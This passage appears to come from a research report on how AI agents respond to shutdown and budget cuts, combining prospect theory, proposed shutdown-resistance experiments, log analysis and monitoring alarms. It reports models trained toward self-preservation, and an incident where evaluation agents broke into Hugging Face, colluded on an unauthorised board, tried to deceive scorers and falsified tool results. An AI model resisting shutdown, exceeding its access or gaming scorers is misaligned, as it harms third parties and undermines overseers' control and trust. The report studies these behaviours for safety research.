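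*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models deliberately trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. In one conversation, such a model, working as a university help desk assistant, argued for its own preservation but did not refuse or deceive. An experiment that failed to detect self-preservation in these models would be too insensitive to rule it out in others.

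### Separating risk attitude from the value of running

A model's reasons for continuing affect how much it would lose by stopping. To measure its risk attitude separately, an experimenter has to vary the chance of success and the penalty for failure independently. Suppose a model earns points that still count after it stops, and continuing is worth V = 100 points to it. It is allowed to try to prevent its shutdown, and it knows its chance of success. If it fails, it stops and loses K points. The table shows the chance of success above which each agent would try, extending the example from the start of the report, where the penalty was 25, to larger penalties.

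| Agent | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| CARA, a = 0.01 | 51% | 73% | 91% |
| Prospect theory, reference point at continued operation | 17% | 36% | 62% |
| Prospect theory, reference point at shutdown | 60% | 79% | 90% |

Testing with a single penalty K cannot separate an agent's risk attitude from the value V it places on continuing. At K = 50, a risk-neutral agent that valued continuing at only 49 points would switch at 51%, just as the CARA agent would. At K = 200, the risk-neutral agent would switch at 80% and the CARA agent at 91%. The experimenter should also measure V directly by asking how many points the model would give up to continue for certain.

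A second measure, which doesn't require V, compares certain shutdown with probable shutdown. The experimenter offers to reduce the chance of shutdown by 30 percentage points, from 100% to 70% in one version and from 60% to 30% in the other, and finds the most points the agent would give up for each reduction. The agent loses these points whether or not it is then shut down. If V is 100, a risk-neutral agent would give up at most 30 points in both versions. The CARA agent would give up 21 in the first and 29 in the second. An agent that follows prospect theory, with its reference point at continued operation, would give up 43 and 17, because it gives extra weight to escaping a certain loss. Changing V changes the amounts but not which is larger.

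The same test can address the rival explanations. As in the budget test proposed earlier, explicit permission removes the conflict between instructions, and repeating the test with another system's shutdown shows whether the model treats its own differently. Offering the choice after the model has submitted its work removes any incentive to finish the task. Placing the choices in recorded work sessions would make them harder to recognise as a test. Testing six probabilities of success and four penalties, with 100 runs of each combination, would take 2,400 runs per model, about a quarter of the number in ShutdownMod, and would measure each rate to within about 10 percentage points.

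## What records of deployed agents could show

In a staged test, the experimenter sets the odds and the penalty for failure. Developers who run agents on real work collect far more decisions, made with real budgets, but they don't control the odds. An agent that takes more risks as its money runs out may prefer to gamble when it is losing. It may also have run out of cautious options, be working on a harder task, or be wrong about how much money it has left. Developers can separate these explanations only if their logs record the options the agent had, the difficulty of the task, and how much money the agent had and thought it had.

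### What to record

A log normally records only the actual result of an action, but assessing an agent's risk attitude requires knowing the other possible results. Developers can estimate the distribution of results by saving the state of a task at the moment of a decision and repeating the action from there many times. Suppose a coding agent can either install an untested fix, with a 70% chance of saving 10 hours and a 30% chance of losing 20, or run the tests first, which saves 1 hour for certain. Both options save 1 hour on average, but the untested fix has a standard deviation of about 14 hours. An agent that consistently prefers such fixes is risk-seeking about time.

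The log also needs to record the budget or time remaining at each decision and the figure the agent was working from, because the two can differ. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens (pieces of text) it generates, from its external budget, such as the money, time and stock its actions commit. An agent can be close to exhausting one while having plenty of the other.

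Developers should record when news of a shutdown or budget cut reached the agent, what the agent was told, and whether it could still change the outcome. The times must be precise enough to show whether each decision came before or after the news.

Finally, the log should record who bears each possible loss, because an agent with limited liability doesn't bear losses beyond what it has left. If the coding agent has only 5 hours left, the untested fix saves it 5.5 hours on average, not counting what it would lose by stopping, but still saves only 1 hour overall.

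### What each explanation predicts

A ruin boundary changes behaviour at low budgets. In Chen's examples, the gambling zone is as wide as one cautious step and the cautious zone is as wide as one loss, so the budget at which the agent switches between gambling and caution should depend on the size of the steps. If every gain, loss and penalty doubled, both zones would double in width. A fixed preference for gambling at low budgets would not produce this shift.

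With a pass/fail reward, how far the agent is from its target matters more than how far it is from ruin. An agent with a reference point should react to news of a loss even if it still has more than enough resources to finish its work.

| Explanation | When high-variance actions become more common | Effect of a cut that leaves ample means |
|---|---|---|
| Ruin boundary | When the cautious action would exhaust the budget | None |
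| Limited liability | When a possible loss exceeds what the agent holds | None |
| Pass/fail reward | When cautious actions can no longer reach the target | None |
| Reference point at the old budget | When the agent learns of the cut | More gambling until the agent adjusts |
| Wrong estimate of the budget | When the agent corrects its estimate | Depends on what the agent now believes |

The announcement of a cut is therefore the most informative moment in the log. The test is imperfect because the agent may also take the announcement as a sign that more cuts will follow, and even a risk-neutral agent would take that into account. Developers can reduce this problem by telling the agent that the cut is final and comparing its behavior with that of an agent that had the smaller budget from the start.

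Fitting a utility function to the whole log would not be enough to establish the agent's risk attitude. In *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026), an agent chooses its exposure to a risky process in advance, and the process stops if its wealth falls to a threshold. The agent's only objective is to maximize the growth rate of its wealth. But interpreting its choices with a standard utility model that ignores the threshold makes its risk aversion seem to change sharply with its position.

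In the usual continuous-time version of that standard model, an agent's exposure is the growth-maximising exposure divided by its coefficient of risk aversion. An analyst who saw an agent take half the growth-maximising exposure would infer a coefficient of 2, and one who saw it take a quarter would infer 4. But the agent's preferences would be the same in both cases, and only its distance from the threshold would have changed. The paper adds that preferences can still matter, so a boundary doesn't explain every cautious choice.

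### A gap near exhaustion, and what could cause it

Suppose a developer classifies 500 decisions by one agent. These numbers are invented for illustration. The agent took high-variance actions in 20 of 400 decisions with an ample budget (5%) and in 12 of 100 decisions near exhaustion (12%), a difference of 7 percentage points. The overall rate is 32 in 500, or 6.4%, so the test statistic is

z = (0.12 − 0.05) / √(0.064 × 0.936 × (1/400 + 1/100)) = 0.07 / 0.0274 ≈ 2.6.

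If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.3 to 13.7 points, so the effect could be large or close to zero.

The calculation treats the decisions as independent, but decisions in the same run usually resemble one another. If they came in runs of 10, with a correlation of 0.1 within each run, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the test statistic would fall to about 1.86, just below the conventional threshold of 1.96.

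Even a reliable gap might have nothing to do with the budget. Hard tasks use more of it, and agents finish many easy tasks before the budget runs low, so decisions near exhaustion come disproportionately from hard tasks. Suppose the agent takes high-variance actions in 4% of decisions on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, whatever its budget:

| Tasks | Ample budget | Near exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
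| Easy | 15 of 375 (4%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Hard | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| All | 20 of 400 (5%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |

The totals match the original example, although the budget has no effect within either group. A developer could discover this by splitting the data by task difficulty, but difficulty is hard to measure, and an agent's own progress can make a task easier or harder.

Randomising the stated budget removes this doubt. The developer starts two copies of an agent from the same saved state, with the same real budget, and randomly picks one to be told that it has plenty left and the other that it is nearly out. The developer then compares only their first decisions, because later ones depend on what each copy has already done. A developer who doesn't want to state a false figure can randomise the real budgets instead. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and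 12%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 250 independent decisions in each group.

This experiment can show that a low budget causes risk-taking, but not why, since a risk-neutral agent near ruin might respond the same way. To isolate the effect of a reference point, the developer can give both copies the same ample budget and tell only one that its budget has just been cut to that level.

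### An alarm built on this signal

A developer might want an alert whenever an agent seems to be gambling to escape a loss. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve agents prone to this, and the alert checks 20 decisions near exhaustion in each run. Suppose also that these agents take high-variance actions in 12% of those decisions, and ordinary agents in 5%.

| Alarm threshold, out of 20 decisions | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
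|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more high-variance actions | 44 | 747 | 5.5% |
| 5 or more | 8 | 25 | about 25% |

At the lower threshold, about 17 of every 18 alerts are false, because ordinary runs outnumber the others by 99 to 1. The higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses 92 of the 100 runs the developer wants to find.

If harder late tasks raised the rate among ordinary agents to 12% as well, the lower threshold would produce about 4,325 false alerts, and only 1% of all alerts would be correct, which is no better than picking runs at random. An alert could still help a developer choose which runs to repeat from a saved state with a larger stated budget.

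### What agents do near a limit

Published accounts of agents near their limits describe early stopping and poor planning more often than gambling. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The model also became more careful about running several tools at once as it approached the limit.

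Leaving a task unfinished is closer to accepting a sure loss than to gambling to avoid it. Taking a shortcut could be a gamble if, for example, it meant skipping tests, but Cognition doesn't report how the results of these shortcuts varied.

Cognition gave the model a window of one million tokens but capped its use at 200,000, and the model then behaved normally. This resembles the experiment with a randomised stated budget, because the model had more apparent room than it could use. The result suggests that the model's estimate of its budget caused the change. However, Cognition gives no success rates for the comparison and doesn't describe random assignment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

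Anthropic also reports, in a post about building long-running coding agents, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work prematurely near what it believed was its context limit. Summarising the earlier conversation to free up space was not enough to stop this, so the developers started fresh agents with notes from the previous ones. The later Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this.

Developers' instructions also influence this behaviour. A sample prompt from Anthropic tells the model not to stop tasks early because of its token budget and to be as persistent as possible even when the budget is nearly used up. An agent following this prompt may look determined to avoid running out of tokens when it is only doing what its developer asked. Anyone analysing logs therefore needs the agent's instructions as well as its actions.

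Wrong estimates can also produce sudden changes late in a run. Lin and colleagues tested five models on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They let each model work without a budget limit, then replayed its progress turn by turn and asked how much more it would need to finish. In all four settings, all five models underestimated this amount more often than they overestimated it.

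In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They typically recognised failure only in the last fifth of the budget. If an agent changed strategy at that point, a log might seem to show desperate measures as the budget ran out, although the agent had only just discovered that its original plan could not work. Lin and colleagues measured these judgements in replays, so their results don't show what the models would have done next.

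The models' optimism led them to waste tokens on failed runs. Stopping runs as soon as the models judged success impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of those tokens, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These findings are compatible with Cognition's report that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. An agent can underestimate both the tokens it has left, which makes it stop too soon, and the tokens it needs, which makes it carry on too long.

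Agents also run out of budget without taking any deliberate risk. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into efficient, reusable tools, 21 of 60 runs ended because the agent exhausted its budget. When the researchers repeated those runs without the cut-off, some improved substantially, so poor budget tracking explained part of the agents' weak results. But the agents ended the other 39 runs voluntarily, and some of those also produced poor solutions.

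Agents can have good reasons to change strategy when their budget is low. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) gave agents a running count of the tool calls they had left, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it to choose different research strategies at high and low budgets. In the paper's example, an agent without the count searched by brute force, used up its resources and failed to answer correctly. A monitor that treated any change near the limit as suspicious would therefore flag good planning.

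### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had budgets that would eventually run out, and many had tasks they could not complete. Researchers from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent's task was to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

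The researchers had AI systems classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail. None of the seven reported categories was avoiding a shutdown or a budget cut.

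An agent given an impossible task was certain to fail if it followed the rules. That failure was a sure loss only if the agent's reference point was passing. Even then, following the rules was dominated for an agent that cared only about its score, so its choice gives no information about its risk attitude.

The records contain an apparent link between low budgets and risk. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, persuading them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruiter told an agent that there was "NO scoring value loss" because it had already seen an answer it was not supposed to have, which the agents believed would disqualify it. In a chart of risk-taking against remaining budget, this recruitment would look like agents gambling when their budgets were nearly gone. But the experiments were meant to help other agents, so the volunteers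 were not trying to rescue themselves.

Two cases suggest that agents' decisions depended more on what they thought they could still lose than on how much budget they had left. One agent agreed to sacrifice its run despite a very large remaining budget, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another was about to submit its work and dropped a risky plan because it estimated the possible benefit at below 5% and the risk of failure at perhaps more than 20%. When only passing matters, cautious and reckless agents would both reject that plan.

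A third agent was more reluctant. It wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, although it already thought its score had suffered. It then appeared to decide that the value to other agents justified giving it up. Its hesitation might reflect some attachment to its remaining time, or only the way people write about such choices. A reflection effect would not predict this reluctance.

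The incident also included something like a mass shutdown early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because of an external process. METR saw no sign that they had expected to run out of budget together. Without advance notice to the agents, there is no period before the shutdown in which to look for a reaction. METR did not carefully study which methods of cheating the agents used as their budgets ran out.

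Further analysis of the records would face practical obstacles. They contained no exact times for individual actions, which the researchers had to reconstruct. About 7% of the transcripts included tool results that agents had falsified, though as far as METR could tell, this happened only in small tests. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and closed to researchers, so for now nobody, inside or outside OpenAI, can rerun those agents' decisions with a different stated budget.

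## How humans and animals differ from trained agents

How people react to a sure loss may not predict how an agent will react to a shutdown or budget cut. People do tend to gamble to avoid a sure loss, but this tendency depends on how they learn the odds and how likely the loss is. Some of the best-known cases of gambling to escape ruin can also be explained without any special attitude to losses.

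### Mirrored problems

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky gave students and university staff pairs of hypothetical choices that differed only in whether the amounts were gains or losses. In one pair, 20% of participants preferred an 80% chance of winning 4,000 to a sure 3,000. When the amounts were losses, 92% preferred the gamble. The gamble averages 3,200 in both cases, so a risk-neutral agent, unlike most participants, would gamble for the gain and accept the sure loss.

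The original 1979 problems had between 64 and 141 participants each. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reports results from repeating 17 of the 20 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries. Of 13 comparisons between problems, 12 replicated in the pooled data, although most effects were smaller than originally found. The reflection effect was the least reliable, replicating in 73% of cases across its five pairs of problems and all the countries, while every other effect replicated in every country.

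The result for the pair with the certain 3,000 replicated in all 19 countries. The weakest result, which replicated in only 16% of them, came from a pair with no certain option: a 20% chance of 4,000 or a 25% chance of 3,000. People split almost evenly between these options for both gains and losses, so they had no preference to reverse. The effect also describes groups better than individuals. Most commonly, a person's choices fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory in five of the 13 comparisons.

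### Learning the odds by trying

The participants in those studies read the odds. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, had students make the same choices from descriptions and from experience. In the experience trials, students clicked on coloured doors and saw how many points they gained or lost. One door always paid 20 points and another paid 40 or nothing with equal probability. Two more doors took away points in the same amounts and with the same odds. In the description trials, students read the amounts, saw the odds on a pie chart and got no feedback.

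The 56 students in the first analysis showed the usual reflection effect when the options were described. With the doors, the effect reversed, and they gambled more often for gains than for losses. Immediate feedback might have made them more excitable, so in a second experiment 27 people learned about the doors first and then made all their choices without feedback. The reversal remained, although the reflection effect in the described choices was no longer statistically significant.

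An unlucky start probably doesn't explain the reversal, because Ludvig and Spetch required students to open every door during an initial block of trials and arranged for each risky door to give good and bad outcomes equally often in that block. Unequal learning rates can't explain the reversal on their own, since a learner that gives extra weight to good surprises gambles for both gains and losses.

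*The description–experience gap* reviews such findings and mentions another explanation, that people remember extreme outcomes best. The extremes here were a gain of 40 and a loss of 40. If students gave each a weight of 60% instead of 50%, the risky doors would seem worth 24 and −24, so the students would gamble for gains and accept the sure loss of 20. However, *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* notes that some studies have reproduced this reversal, while others found risk aversion over gains.

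Rare outcomes complicate the comparison further. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students problems with small real payoffs. Half read the odds. The others sampled the payoffs by pressing two buttons as often as they liked, then made one choice that counted. Four of the six problems included a certain option, and the gamble in each of those four averages 3.2.

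| Certain option | Gamble | Gambled after reading the odds | Gambled after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 3 | 80% chance of gaining 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Gain of 3 | 10% chance of gaining 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

Each percentage comes from 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. In every row, those who sampled chose as if the rarer outcome mattered less. They were more willing to accept the sure loss in the third row, where the rarer outcome is escaping without a loss, and more willing to risk the disaster in the fourth, where the disaster is the rarer outcome. Experience moved people towards the option with the better average in the first and third rows and away from it in the other two, so it doesn't simply make people risk-neutral.

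Part of the gap arose because the students didn't know the odds. They sampled the two buttons a median of 15 times in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 10% probability.

*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* distinguishes this kind of free sampling from designs in which every draw counts and people get feedback on either the chosen option alone or both options. Ordinary reinforcement learning most resembles the version with feedback on the chosen option alone. The classic human results come from people who read the odds, so they are a closer match for language models than for small trained agents. Even after a long training run, an agent can be in the same position as Hertwig and colleagues' students if shutdown almost never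 occurred during training.

### The dispute over loss aversion

Researchers disagree more about loss aversion than about the reflection effect. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024) reports a mean loss aversion factor of 1.955 across 607 estimates from 150 articles, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. But this average can hide differences that depend on how each study measured the factor.

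In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, Walasek and Stewart (2014) proposed that the loss-aversion factor reflects the gains and losses people have been seeing. In a simple version of this idea, a person judges each amount by its position within the range on offer. If gains go up to 40 and losses up to 20, a gain of 20 and a loss of 10 are both halfway, so the person accepts a 50-50 gamble only if the gain is more than twice the loss. This looks like a factor of 2. If the ranges were swapped, the same person would appear to have a factor of 0.5. Walasek and Stewart varied the ranges in four experiments and reported that loss aversion could disappear and even reverse.

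André and De Langhe (2021) argue that these results do not show that loss aversion disappears or reverses, and attribute the pattern to the way loss aversion was estimated. A reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains and losses experienced*, maintains that the range affects which gambles people accept, but also argues that the estimated factor is not a reliable measure of loss aversion. Other researchers have since weakened loss aversion by changing the mix of amounts, but could not reproduce the reversal.

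*On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) lists six experimental manipulations that make loss-averse choices more likely, including using large nominal amounts and presenting the safe option as the status quo. However, people may keep the status quo out of inertia. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) discusses this among other alternative explanations in its account of a 2018 critique by Gal and Rucker. Collins concludes that people's responses to risky bets are better evidence for loss aversion, but that it appears mainly under certain conditions, including material stakes.

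Loss aversion is particularly disputed for small stakes. Yechiam (2018) argues that researchers over-interpreted much of the early evidence. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports mixed results for a 2020 defence of loss aversion. The original design produced loss aversion again, but five studies with 2,001 people found none for small amounts when gains and losses were presented symmetrically and in random order.

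None of this directly threatens the reflection effect, because the loss-aversion factor cancels out when every outcome is a loss. The curvature of the value function does matter, and the evidence for it is stronger. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, collected 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers and found that, on average, sensitivity to gains and losses diminishes as the amounts grow, as prospect theory describes. The results also varied systematically with the measuring procedure.

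The dispute affects predictions about an agent that has already adjusted to shutdown. In the earlier example, where success is worth 100 and failure −25, such an agent resists shutdown when its chance of success is above about 37%. That threshold falls to about 32% with a loss-aversion factor of 1.955, and to about 14% with no loss aversion. The factor makes no difference to an agent whose reference point is still continued operation.

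### Hungry animals, losing gamblers and failing banks

A small bird in winter has to eat enough during the day to survive the night. Suppose it needs 50 units of energy and can feed from a steady source or a variable one with the same average. If its total intake follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its chance of survival is

P = Φ((μ − 50)/σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. These are the results for illustrative standard deviations of 2 and 10:

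| Average intake | Survival, steady source | Survival, variable source |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 45 | 0.6% | 31% |

A bird that maximises its chance of survival should switch to a variable food source when a steady one will not keep it alive. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule. It has the same structure as the task in which an agent needed 10 points to pass, and it explains the switch without assuming any attitude to losses. In one experiment, yellow-eyed juncos switched between feeders in roughly this way, but experiments on other species have given mixed results. Animals also have to learn the odds by trying, so biases in learning, as well as hunger, may affect their choices.

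A gambler trying to break even is different, because being behind doesn't by itself make the safe choice fatal. In Collins's worked example, a man values a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −2√x. He turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, because the bet is worth about −4.8 to him and declining is worth 0. Then he loses a wallet containing $100. If he still measures outcomes from his earlier wealth, declining the bet leaves him $100 down, which is worth −20. Accepting gives him an even chance of ending up $10 up or $200 down, and that chance is worth about −12.6, so he accepts. Once he gets used to the loss, he turns the bet down again.

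This is a risk attitude in the full sense, because adapting changes the man's reference point but not his wealth. Real bets are harder to interpret, because someone who needs $100 for tomorrow's rent has a target like the bird's and would gamble after losing the money even without any special feeling about losses.

Failing banks most closely resemble agents with limited liability. Suppose a bank has assets of 95 and owes its depositors 100. If it closes now, the owners get nothing and the depositors recover 95. Its managers could instead make a loan with a 20% chance of raising the assets to 120 and an 80% chance of lowering them to 80. The assets would then be worth 88 on average, but the owners would receive 20 if the loan succeeded, or 4 on average. The depositors' average recovery would fall to 84, and the government would bear the loss if it insured their deposits.

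Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and often cite the insolvent American savings and loan associations that stayed open in the 1980s. The loan can't leave the owners worse off than closing the bank would, and it might leave them better off, so even very cautious owners would want it. A manager who might lose a career or face prosecution might refuse. Regulators can also act earlier. If the bank still had assets of 105, its owners would be risking a certain 5 for the same chance of 20, and would turn it down.

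### Comparing people and agents

| Point of comparison | People and animals | Trained agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reference point | Current position, expectations or past outcomes; for a hungry animal, the intake it needs | Expected return has none, but a starting estimate, a target or the wording of a prompt can act as one | Measured for wording; derived for return; conjectured for shutdown |
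| Effect of wording | Loss wording encourages gambling | None if the agent sees only numbers; large in some language models | Measured in people and language models |
| Effect of wealth | Depends on whether the person has adapted to a gain or loss | None for an agent with constant absolute risk aversion; large near a ruin boundary | Derived |
| Cost of failure | Can include debt, injury, punishment or death | Often no worse than accepting the loss, unless designers add a penalty | Derived from each situation |
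| Meaning of termination | Irreversible death | No further reward, which can be a loss or a gain; operators may be able to restart the agent | Derived for reward; conjectured for language models |
| Many copies | None | Copies can share losses or make many attempts | Derived; conjectured for what copies care about |
| Effect of training | Feedback corrects some distortions; knowing about loss aversion changes little | Fine-tuning can greatly change choices between gambles | Measured, mostly for gains in language models |

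Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which wording influenced people's choices even when the payoffs were real. People's reference points are also less fixed than the usual examples suggest. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* proposes that people who receive a series of rewards may judge each new one against the average so far, or against the middle of the range. A gain smaller than that reference point would then count as a loss.

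Unlike a human, a trained agent can be copied, and the same agent can look nearly risk-neutral or extremely cautious depending on whether its copies share losses and whether their results are independent. Suppose 100 copies of an agent with a = 0.01 each face an even chance of losing 100. If each copy counts only its own loss, it would accept a sure loss of up to 62 to avoid the gamble, as before. If the results are independent and the copies divide the total loss equally, good and bad results mostly cancel out, and each copy would accept a sure loss of only about 50.1, which is almost risk-neutral. But if a single event decides the outcome for all the copies and each counts the total loss, they would accept a sure loss of about 99.3 per copy.

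Running many copies of an agent can also make an unlikely success probable. If one success is enough and each attempt has a 1% chance, 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once 63% of the time. But copies of the same model may all fail for the same reason, which would leave the group's chance much closer to 1%.

Training may be the largest practical difference. In the 19-country replication, knowing about loss aversion was associated with a difference in only two of 13 comparisons, and both differences were small. *The description–experience gap* reports that people who read the odds and also get feedback after each choice distort probabilities at first, but less over time. Fine-tuning on low-stakes gambles changed Qwen3-8B's choices far more, although the tests mainly involved possible gains.

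### From people to agents

Whether people's gambling is evidence that an agent will gamble depends on why the people gambled. The third problem in Hertwig and colleagues' table can be restated as a budget cut in which an agent with 10 processor hours must either give up 3 hours or accept an 80% chance of losing 4. In the original problem, 72% of the people who read the odds gambled.

Suppose the agent's job needs 8 hours and an unfinished job is worth nothing. The sure cut leaves 7 hours, so an agent that cares only about finishing will take the gamble, which offers its only chance. The inference is right here because the agent is in the same situation as the hungry bird. We could have predicted the choice from the job's requirements without the human percentage. If the job needed 7 hours, the same agent would take the cut, regardless of what people choose. Chen similarly presents the ruin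 model as a case where such patterns are optimal, not as an explanation of human behaviour.

If every hour is equally valuable to the agent, risk-neutral and risk-averse agents both accept the sure cut of 3 hours, because the gamble loses 3.2 hours on average. A language model might still gamble if it had learned from text the human tendency to gamble to avoid a sure loss. Loss wording affected Chandramouli and Gernand's models, which makes this plausible, but the leading reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' tests mostly chose the option with the better average. No experiment has yet traced this tendency from a base model through to decisions about the model's own budget, so the idea that agents acquire it from human text remains a conjecture.

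The inference fails if the agent doesn't count the outcome as a loss, perhaps because it has adapted to the smaller budget or gains nothing from running longer. It also fails if the agent has learned constant absolute risk aversion over losses as well as gains. It can fail if the agent learned the odds from experience, since only 44% of the people who learned them that way gambled on this problem.

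People tend to avoid a gamble with a rare, large loss when they read the odds, but to take it when they learn about the outcomes by sampling. Suppose resisting a cut worth 3 has a 90% chance of avoiding any loss and a 10% chance of a penalty worth 32. A language model that reads these odds and imitates people would usually accept the cut, as did 64% of the people who read the odds in Hertwig and colleagues' study. An agent that learned from a handful of attempts might never have encountered the penalty, and could resist as readily as the people who sampled the outcomes, 72% of whom gambled.
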